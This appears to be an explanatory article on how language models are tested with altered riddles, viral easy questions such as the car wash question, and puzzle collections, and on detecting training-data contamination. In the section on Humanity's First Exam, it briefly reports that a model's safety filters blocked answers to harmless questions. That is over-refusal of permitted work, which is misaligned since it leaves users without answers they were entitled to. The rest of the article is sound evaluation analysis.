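Models that reason at length before answering did better, though the accuracy of many still varied widely. The researchers mostly tested these models on newer versions of the puzzle, including one about Alice's male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of those. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning solved 94% of MATH-500, a benchmark of difficult school mathematics problems, but only 0.3% of the problems about Alice's friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on average across three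 of the newer puzzles.

The newest of the main models tested, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, but the problem hasn't entirely gone away since. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that even the best current models are less reliable across close variants of an easy question than their single-try scores suggest.

### Do people fall for altered riddles too?

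People also give remembered answers to altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Making this kind of mistake therefore hardly proves that a model doesn't reason.

Neither study measured how well people answer these questions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote that models did significantly worse than humans on altered riddles, but they didn't test people on the riddles. The human results in their paper are the marks people gave the models' answers. Nezhurina and colleagues described the question about Alice as easy for adults and arguably for children, but gave no human scores in their main text.

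A third study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), did include a human baseline and newer models. It used 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each with the trick removed. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people at Princeton University answered six questions each, three original and three altered.

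On average, the models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the variants. People did better on the variants, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

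| | Originals recited almost exactly | Originals solved | Altered variants solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered variant. This pattern is much better evidence of interference from memory than a few amusing replies are. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many altered riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, even though the two recited equally many, so memorizing a riddle evidently doesn't always prevent a model from solving an altered version.

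Fascendini and colleagues concluded that current language models cannot yet flexibly choose a way of reasoning that suits the problem. But Gemini did better than people on both kinds of riddle in their own results, which contradicts this conclusion. They also say that all the models answered quickly, without extended reasoning. In the earlier study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 altered riddles that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 failed. The other 2026 models might well have done better with more time to think.

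The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Each participant saw ordinary and altered riddles mixed together and could learn that some had no trick, whereas the models got each question separately. More importantly, most participants apparently didn't know the riddles. The researchers excluded only eight of 600 answers because a participant had seen the riddle before, and people failed half of the originals. Somebody who doesn't know the riddle about the horse called Sunday has no old answer to repeat, whereas people get the Moses question wrong because they know the story. A fairer test would give the altered riddles to people who could already solve the originals.

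The wording may also have encouraged the models' mistakes. Many variants still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. The researchers accepted some inventive, logically valid answers, including a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday. But for "when is the end of Christmas?", they accepted only 25 December, although in many churches Christmas lasts until early January.

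### What one altered riddle is worth

These results make it possible to put rough numbers on a challenge claim. Suppose that a new model performs either like Gemini 3.1 Pro in this test or like Claude Opus 4.6, and that someone wants to know which. If it solves one of the original riddles, the likelihood ratio in favour of Gemini is

0.960 / 0.977 ≈ 0.98

which is practically no evidence either way. If it solves one altered variant, the ratio is

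0.860 / 0.346 ≈ 2.5

which is some evidence, but not much. If it solves five altered variants of different riddles, the ratio rises to about 2.5⁵, or nearly 100.

This works only if the tester reports every result. If the model solves three of the five and fails two, the ratio is

(0.860 / 0.346)³ × (0.140 / 0.654)² ≈ 0.7

which slightly favours Opus. A post that mentioned only the three successes would give readers a ratio of about 15 in favour of Gemini.

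The calculation also assumes that the five riddles are independent, so five versions of the question about Alice would be weaker evidence than five different riddles. The ratio compares two ways of handling altered riddles, so neither Opus 4.6's low score nor Gemini's high score shows how well the model reasons about mathematics or programming.

### When the altered versions become famous

An altered riddle is useful only while models haven't learned its new answer. Nezhurina and colleagues published the question about Alice in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the next month, was right almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a version that the researchers had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is seven,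 including Bob.)

The researchers suspected that the published question had leaked into Claude's training data. To see whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of that question, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did poorly on the version with both of them. This shows that training on a known variant can produce the same pattern, but not that it did so for Claude. A month is a short time for a new question to get into a model's training data, and some people might also find the version with two siblings harder to follow.

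The experiment with Llama suggests that changing a puzzle's names and numbers may not be enough. Testers can more safely change how the people or objects in the puzzle are related, and either write the variant after the model's release or keep it private. Newer models could also have learned the answers to the Princeton riddles, because Fascendini and colleagues published all 30 pairs with their answer keys. If a model released in 2027 solves every one, it may have learned to read riddles more carefully or may only have memorized the published answers.

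Fascendini and colleagues suggested training a model on such pairs and then checking whether it improves at anything besides riddles. It would also be worth checking that the model can still solve ordinary riddles, because a model that had learned to take every riddle literally would do very well on the altered variants but fail to explain how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay the night and leave on Sunday.

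## Large puzzle collections and the search for contamination

The Princeton riddles are now online with their answers, so a future model might repeat the answers instead of solving the riddles. To find out how much publication helps models, researchers have used much larger collections of puzzles that people wrote for each other, most of which have been online for years.

### Thirteen years of radio puzzles

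The Sunday Puzzle on the American radio network NPR gives listeners a word puzzle every week and a few days to solve it. In one, listeners had to find a greeting from another country whose letters can be rearranged to spell the capital of a neighbouring country. The answer is "ni hao", which becomes Hanoi. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) collected 594 of these puzzles from thirteen years of transcripts. They left out puzzles with many valid answers, including one that had drawn 1,500 correct replies.

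The models received only the text of each puzzle. A program marked a reply as right if it contained every phrase in the official answer, so a model that mentioned the right answer but gave a different final answer could pass. OpenAI's o1 did best with 61%, followed by o3-mini with 48%.

Wu and colleagues thought it quite likely that the models had trained on the transcripts, which give the answers. They therefore compared the models' accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024, since recent models were unlikely to have trained on the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). If the date had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 13% of the time.

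The researchers found no clear advantage for older puzzles, but they didn't rule one out. The programme sets only one puzzle a week, so there can't have been many new ones. The reported statistics are also consistent with a test on nine pairs of scores, one for each model. All the models answered the same few new puzzles. If those happened to be easy, every model would have scored higher on them, which could have hidden a benefit from having seen the old ones.

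In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 18% of the puzzles when it answered immediately and 45% when it reasoned at length first. It had the same training data both times, so whatever it had memorised, most of its successes depended on the extra reasoning.

### A Russian quiz in two languages

*What? Where? When?* is a Russian television quiz in which teams of six have 60 seconds to agree on an answer. For *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) took 3,789 questions from a public archive of the game. They removed questions that needed a picture or prop or depended too heavily on Russian language and culture, translated the rest into English, and kept 2,061 that they classified as creative.

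In one question, French craftsmen give Thomas Jefferson a present made from African materials. Two parts are now missing, perhaps because someone removed them to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The missing parts are the two kings from a chess set, but one model answered "chains and shackles".

GPT-4o marked the answers, using the official solution, its explanation and any accepted alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 85.7% in Russian and 76.0% in English. The archive is in Russian, so the researchers suspected that Gemini had seen the questions there.

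Translation could also explain some of the gap. One question asks what makes film viewers side with d'Artagnan, and adds that "Barbarossa" was one too. In Russian, *plan* means both a film shot and a military plan, and Barbarossa was the German plan to invade the Soviet Union. A model that worked this out and answered "plan" got no credit, because the answer in the English key was "close-up". GPT-5.4 had an even larger gap than Gemini, scoring 68.2% in Russian and 53.5% in English.

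Ismayilzada and colleagues tested Gemini for exposure to the questions as follows:

1. They took the 580 questions that it had answered correctly in Russian but not in English.
2. GPT-4o wrote three copies of each question with a few words changed.
3. In a first quiz, Gemini had to pick out the original from options A to D. Three options were altered copies and D was "none of the above", which was always correct. Gemini chose A 187 times, B 60 times, C 47 times and D 273 times, and gave 13 invalid answers. It evidently tended to avoid B and C.
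4. In a second quiz, the researchers put the original in position B or C, chosen at random. They ran this quiz three times.

Gemini picked the original 72%, 73% and 74% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In the first quiz, it had chosen B and C each less than 25% of the time. The method comes from *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), which recommends putting the original in an unpopular position so that a habit of choosing A, for example, isn't mistaken for memory.

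The result makes it likely that Gemini had seen many of these questions, but the researchers reported no control. Gemini might have picked the originals because they read most naturally, since experienced quiz writers had polished them and GPT-4o had swapped words in the copies. Giving Gemini the same quiz with questions written after its training would show how often it picks originals it hasn't seen.

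A model could also recognise a question without remembering its answer. The researchers didn't run the quiz on the questions that Gemini got wrong in Russian. If it recognised those just as often, recognition wouldn't explain its success on the others. Reasoning again made a big difference, as GPT-5.4 scored only 26.5% in Russian when it answered without reasoning first.

### Twelve years of puzzles from a website

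The largest of the three collections comes from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for others to solve. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, gathered 23,777 puzzles posted between May 2014 and June 2026. They call the answers community-verified, meaning that the person who posted the puzzle, who normally knew the solution already, accepted an answer as correct. One of the researchers, who knows the site well, estimated that about 99% of these answers are right but that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer.

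Nine models tried 255 of the text puzzles. A program first checked whether each answer exactly matched the accepted one, ignoring details such as punctuation. If it didn't, Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether the two meant the same thing. This second step accounted for roughly half of the answers marked right, so the researchers repeated it with two other models as judges. No score changed by more than 1.6 points. GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%.

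No model solved a riddle about something that is "gone before you know it" but goes on and on. The accepted answer is pi, or pie, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both said time, which many people would consider at least as good.

The researchers also ran these two models twice on the puzzles without hints, about 210 for each model, with identical prompts and the temperature set to zero. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. Someone who used one of those puzzles as their favourite test could easily have announced that the model had learned to solve it, or had got worse.

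To check for contamination, Sharma and colleagues compared nine models' results on old puzzles with their results on 56 posted in May and June 2026. All nine did worse on the new ones. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Training data ends | Puzzles from 2020 or earlier | Puzzles from May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | by April 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
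| GPT-5.6 Sol | by April 2026 | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | by April 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% |

The lower scores on the new puzzles suggest that models have an advantage on published ones, but the new puzzles may just be harder. Only Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 had drops of more than twice the standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance. The training data of Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 runs into June 2026, so those two models could have seen some of the new puzzles, yet they still did much worse on them. Six of the nine models also did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, which had been online for longer.

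Whatever caused the drop, GPT-6.1 Sol still solved two thirds of the puzzles that people posted after its training data ended, so it can't have memorised the solutions to those exact puzzles.

Sharma and colleagues also gave models puzzles that included a picture, but left the picture out. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 28% of them. It probably worked out the answers from the text rather than remembering them, since it did no worse on puzzles posted after its training data ended (31.6%) than on those from 2020 or earlier (25.5%).

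### Completing the question

Comparing dates requires new puzzles that are as hard as the old ones. Testers can also look directly for signs of memorization by checking whether a model can complete a truncated question, as the Princeton researchers did with their riddles.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this test goes wrong by giving seven openly available models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of mathematics problems. These included 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American school competition. All seven models were older than the 2026 problems, and four were older than the 2025 ones.

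Given the first 40% or 60% of an AIME problem, no model completed the text exactly. Given 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, and 6.2% of the time on the 2026 problems, which can't have been in their training data. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess even if the problem wasn't in its training data.

The length of the missing part also mattered on an older benchmark. When near-matches were counted too, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to have memorized 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Riddles and jokes are often very short, so this problem is likely to affect them more.

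The test can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, could complete 54.6% of them exactly. DeepSeek trained a copy of that model to imitate R1's reasoning, and the new model completed only 2.6%. It may well have lost the ability to recite the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand therefore advises treating a negative result as weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

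Memorisation can be harder to detect in commercial models because their developers build in safeguards against reproducing training text word for word (*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, 2026).

### Answering without reasoning

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for remembered answers instead of remembered wording. In one of their examples, six books form a 12-inch stack with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 pages. They wrote a matching problem about five notebooks in a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch, where the average is 270 pages.

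A model that works through the steps can easily solve both. If it has to answer immediately, it may do better on the familiar problem because it has memorized "160". The researchers therefore had models answer without reasoning first and compared their accuracy on familiar and renumbered problems.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had said its training data included the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They made one version of these problems with new wording but the same numbers, and another with new numbers. When the model could reason before answering, it solved 94.6% of the reworded problems and 96.2% of the renumbered ones, which gave no sign that it had memorized them. When it had to answer at once, it solved 42.3% of the reworded problems but 33.2% of the renumbered ones. On a similar set published after the model's training, the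 gap almost disappeared (23.3% and 22.2%).

The method depends on the renumbered problems being as hard as the originals. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) lists this kind of similarity as a requirement of any test that compares questions with altered copies. This requirement is easier to meet for arithmetic than for a riddle or a pun, which may have no number to change.

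Lan and colleagues turn the result into a "contamination confidence" score. They start with *p*, the probability of seeing such a large gap if there were no contamination. When *p* is below about 0.37, they calculate

*B* = 1 / (−e × *p* × ln *p*)

confidence = *B* / (*B* + 1)

where e is about 2.718. *B* is an upper limit on the likelihood ratio in favour of contamination, so the score is generous to that hypothesis. If *p* is 0.05, the confidence is 0.71, and if *p* is 0.01, it is 0.89. A score of 0.5 means that the test found no evidence, and shouldn't be read as a 50% chance of contamination.

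GPT-4o scored above 0.85 on both GSM8K and MATH-500, while GPT-5.1 scored about 0.5. The researchers stressed that they made no claim about what was in GPT-5.1's training data. They also expect that simply asking commercial models not to reason may become less effective.

### Why a single puzzle is so hard to check

These tests need many questions. Lan and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of a mathematics benchmark, then tried to detect this contamination from the model's answers. On a 50-question test, the model got 28% of the original questions right and 18% of the versions with changed numbers, which gave a confidence of only 0.58 that it was contaminated. Confidence rose to 0.89 with 200 questions and 0.999 with 500.

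Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain why. Suppose that a model has seen a share *α* of the questions in a test, and that having seen a question shifts the detector's score by *s* standard deviations on average. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly

number of questions ≈ (2.486 / (*α* × *s*))²

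If *s* is 1, the tester needs about 620 questions when the model has seen a tenth of them, and about 2,500 when it has seen a twentieth. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable when it called for only a few questions, but it shows how quickly the number needed grows as the share the model has seen shrinks. A test that finds no contamination may have been too weak to detect it. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 checks for contamination gave the right result.

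Methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a large dataset are improving. The method in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) needs only a model's output. It identified 116 of 129 datasets that models had trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they had not. Older methods that also rely only on output identified at most 51 of the 129.

None of this helps much with a single riddle. If a model recites the second half of a long puzzle that its author thought was private, that is good evidence of a leak, but the author learns very little if the model doesn't recite it.

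### Close relatives of test questions

Contamination is even harder to detect when questions have been reworded. According to *DVD* (2026), widely used detection methods give unstable results when a model has trained on variants of a question. If the training data is public, researchers can search it for such variants, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3.

Searching for matching words wasn't enough, so the researchers used a program that converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They processed about 260 gigabytes this way, including all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of the text from earlier stages. For each test problem, they took some of the closest matches and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem. They then used Gemini 3 Pro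 to check the pairs that Flash had accepted.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates, but missed 30.4% of one harder-to-spot kind of duplicate, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher than reported.

They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were closely related to any given problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. That was enough for every problem to have at least one related example. They also found that the training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, even though Olmo's developers had tried to filter such copies out. The developers have since fixed this.

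Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether a share this small matters, using MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories such as murder mysteries. They wrote four close variants of each of 125 problems and mixed these 500 texts with 9,500 ordinary training examples. They trained three small models on the mixture and compared them with copies trained only on ordinary examples.

After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on those 125 problems. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 problems from the benchmark, even though the mixture contained no related problems written for those. Training on some problems had therefore helped the models solve others of the same kind.

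The effect may be larger or smaller in commercial models. All three models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters, and one in twenty of their training examples resembled the benchmark, which is a large share even if the number of such examples per problem was realistic. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the comparison model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. In separate experiments, training on relatives of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one type lowered scores by more than eight points. Training on relatives of MBPP exercises raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than preparing for one test. Spiesberger and colleagues warned that people could misread their work as "debunking" language models' abilities, when it shows only that such gains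 are partly shallow.

### Old tricks in new puzzles

A model can't have memorised the answer to a puzzle's exact text if nobody has published the puzzle and its author hasn't typed it into chatbots. It may still have learned the trick from other puzzles, just as it could have learned the familiar premises of the jokes in Google's PaLM paper.

All nine models in Sharma and colleagues' test solved a riddle about the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space (the answer is the letter E). Anyone can quickly write a new riddle of this kind, such as "What opens every envelope and closes every cage?" Even if the new riddle appears nowhere on the web, training on dozens of other riddles about letters would prepare a model well for it.

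Professional testers also need puzzles that models haven't seen. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), researchers wrote 39 word puzzles in the style of the Sunday Puzzle and kept 19 after removing those that were ambiguous or too easy. The wording was new, but models could have learned the style from decades of published puzzles.

A model that recognises a familiar trick in new words has still done more than repeat memorised text, and people solve riddles this way too. How much more it has done depends on how different the new puzzle is from the most similar published one, so an author who calls a puzzle bulletproof should search for earlier uses of its trick as well as its text.

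The author can also try an altered variant. "What opens every envelope and closes every drawer?" looks almost the same as the original, but "drawer" doesn't end in E, so a sensible answer is "a hand" rather than "the letter E".

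## The car wash question and an exam built from easy questions

People who call a puzzle bulletproof have usually tried to make it hard, but in February 2026 a question spread across social media because it was so easy. It began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" The original post, dated 15 February, showed replies from four chatbots, all of which recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *The Model Says Walk*, 2026).

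One model's argument for walking, quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, was that "You'll spend longer starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot". That may be true, but anyone who walks will arrive at the car wash without the car. According to IBM, AI sceptics took such replies as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

Many models answered two instead of three to the older question of how many Rs are in "strawberry", because they receive text as tokens and have no direct access to the individual letters. Tokenisation can't explain the car wash mistake, which has nothing to do with spelling.

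### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The widest test of the question came out four days after the original post. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes how the software company Opper asked 53 models the question once each, with no other instructions. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times.

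| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The models answered correctly about as often in both rounds, with 11 right answers out of 53 (21%) in the first and 106 out of 530 (20%) in the second. Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" because only five of the 11 models that succeeded in the first round were right every time in the second, but being right every time is a stricter standard than being right once.

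For individual models, though, a single try was often misleading. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in six of the next ten tries. Sonar's one correct answer rested on the odd argument that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. Its later answers contained the same argument but recommended walking.

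To see whether people would do better, Opper had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich wrote that this beat 48 of the 53 models, but it beat only 46, because seven models got at least eight out of ten.

Wunderlich also said that GPT-5, which got seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. The survey didn't measure how reliable any one person is, because each person answered only once. Perhaps 71.5% of people would get the question right every time and the rest would always get it wrong. The conditions differed too. People chose between two buttons and had little incentive to think carefully, while the models had to explain their answers.

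Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave simple questions about everyday situations to 142 people, who got 71% right. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people often got this wrong. When people in a second group were later shown the questions they had missed, they tended to make the same mistakes again and even defended them. GPT-5.2 scored 87% on these questions, although it had failed the car wash question ten times out of ten.

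### How the prompt changes the answer

Performance on the car wash question also depends heavily on the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. With the bare question, the model never recommended driving. Telling it about the user's car and where the car was parked raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it instead to work through the situation, task, action and result raised the rate to 85%, and a prompt that combined everything reached 100%. Jo suggested that stating the task first makes the model spell out the goal, washing the car, before it reaches a conclusion.

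A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same four-part instruction on its own, the model answered correctly in all 100 tries. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

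Some of the failures may come from what the question leaves out. Few people would ask it seriously, so a listener might suspect an unstated detail, such as the car already being at the car wash. One user got GPT-5.2 to recommend driving just by adding that the car was at home. A person wouldn't normally need to be told this, but the change suggests that the model could work out the answer once it knew where the car was.

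### Better models or a familiar question?

Opper published its results so soon after the original post that the models it tested, including the five that were right every time, can't have been trained on the discussion that followed. Later models might have been trained on hundreds of explanations of the joke.

In March 2026, the blogger chorrocks tried a version of the car wash question with a distance of 100 feet on nine AI systems, and roughly half of them failed (*The Carwash Test*). In May, *The Carwash Test, Part II* added 51 runs, 21 of which failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with extended reasoning off. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 passed.

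DeepSeek R1 seemed to have improved. In April it had reached the right answer in its reasoning, then decided that the question was a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it still noticed the resemblance to a riddle but kept the right answer. chorrocks concluded that DeepSeek had updated the model, but didn't claim to know whether the car wash question had anything to do with the update. But each setting got only one try. Even without an update, a model that is right half the time has a one in four chance of failing the first test and passing the second.

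Claude models passed whenever they could set the length of their own reasoning. But chorrocks acknowledged that people had tested Claude on this question more than they had tested any other company's models, and that outsiders can't tell whether exposure to the question had influenced Claude's training.

### When the car can stay at home

Li and colleagues designed a better check, in which someone wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever the words "car wash" appear will get this wrong.

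They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In one version of each question, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting choice, and in the other a small change removes the requirement. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but a lamp isn't. The researchers fixed the questions and answers, using human ratings, before they tried each batch on any model. They then asked ten models each question seven times and calculated

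selectivity = P(cautious choice | requirement applies) − P(cautious choice | requirement removed)

where the cautious choice is the one that meets the requirement, such as driving. A model that always drives gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect one gets 1 − 0 = 1.

The table compares four models' results on these questions with their results in Opper's test. The third column covers only the 16 questions that, like the car wash question, require some object to be at the destination.

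| | Car wash question, right out of ten | Right when an object must be there | Right when any requirement applies | Too cautious when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 96% | 99% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 48% | 87% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 69% | 94% | 23% |

Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong in all ten of Opper's tries, but it correctly answered 69% of the most similar questions and 94% of all the questions with a hidden requirement. The two tests used different formats, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the car wash question is unusually hard for models. This is to be expected, because people shared it for that reason. Anyone who judged Sonnet 4.5's common sense by this question would have seriously underestimated it.

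Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, never missed a requirement, but it was too cautious in 18% of cases where there was none. Its selectivity of 0.82 put it in fourth place. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87. The researchers chose the questions using those raters' answers, so the human score is somewhat inflated.

Li and colleagues also measured whether seven openly available models found "walk" or "drive" the more probable answer as the distance to the car wash increased from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a coffee shop. Six of the models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. Their preference for walking to the coffee shop started out stronger but faded with distance in much the same way. Needing the car therefore made driving more attractive to the models,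 but it should have ruled out walking at any distance.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only slightly preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. It had been right once in ten tries in Opper's test, where it had to write out a reason instead of having its word probabilities compared.

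The paired questions make it harder to pass by remembering one famous answer. Li and colleagues still warned that exposure to the car wash question could have raised scores on questions where a requirement applies, and that the pairs only partly correct for this. Opus 4.6 passed in February, before it could plausibly have seen the question, so exposure doesn't explain its success on it. For models trained later, nobody has cleanly separated better reasoning from familiarity with the question.

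### Building an exam from embarrassing mistakes

None of these car wash tests covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published results for these newer models on other easy questions. They built their test, Humanity's First Exam, as follows:

1. They collected widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, added other examples, and sorted the skills involved into 23 groups.
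2. They wrote 321 new questions. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.
3. They wrote four close variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Six questions dropped out because the researchers couldn't find enough such variants.
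4. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. The researchers removed questions that fewer than three of them solved, then removed ambiguous questions and ones with wrong answer keys.
5. They dropped one variant from each remaining set, which left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that aren't steaming. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

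The researchers tested 18 models six times on each question. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

This measure of consistency is very strict. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

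C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. To get the score for a family, the researchers multiply the results for its four questions. A model that gets 23 of its 24 tries in a family right therefore scores only 33% for that family.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and scored 92.4% for consistency. If its mistakes had been random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. Its consistency score was higher because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. The researchers therefore learned little about this model by repeating a question, and most of its inconsistency was between variants.

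Other models also varied from one try to the next, and some lost points for causes unrelated to reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try but scored only 63.0% for consistency. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of its answers to harmless questions. Counting all its missing answers as correct would have raised its consistency score to 67.4%.

A single variant of a question often caused most of the wrong answers. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. As with the question about Alice's brother, a tester's verdict would depend on which version they happened to pick.

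People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final exam correctly. The best models score higher than that on a single try, so the exam doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than those models. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. People scored 80.3% on all 315 original questions that reached that stage. No person answered all four versions four times, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 86%.

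### Mistakes of seeing

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to the same cause. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases that Fable examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong part.

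Longer reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model can misread a picture and then reason well from the misreading. The exam's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well models reason in words. On question families without pictures, the nine leading models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency.

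The car wash type of mistake still occurred too. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of the question instead of the one asked, as with altered classic riddles, or accepted a false premise.

### What happens when a test keeps only the misses

The exam is an example of adversarial filtering, because every question in it had already defeated some model. The effect of such a filter is easiest to see with one model. Suppose that it gets 900 out of 1,000 easy questions right every time, and each of the other 100 right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

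(900 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 95%

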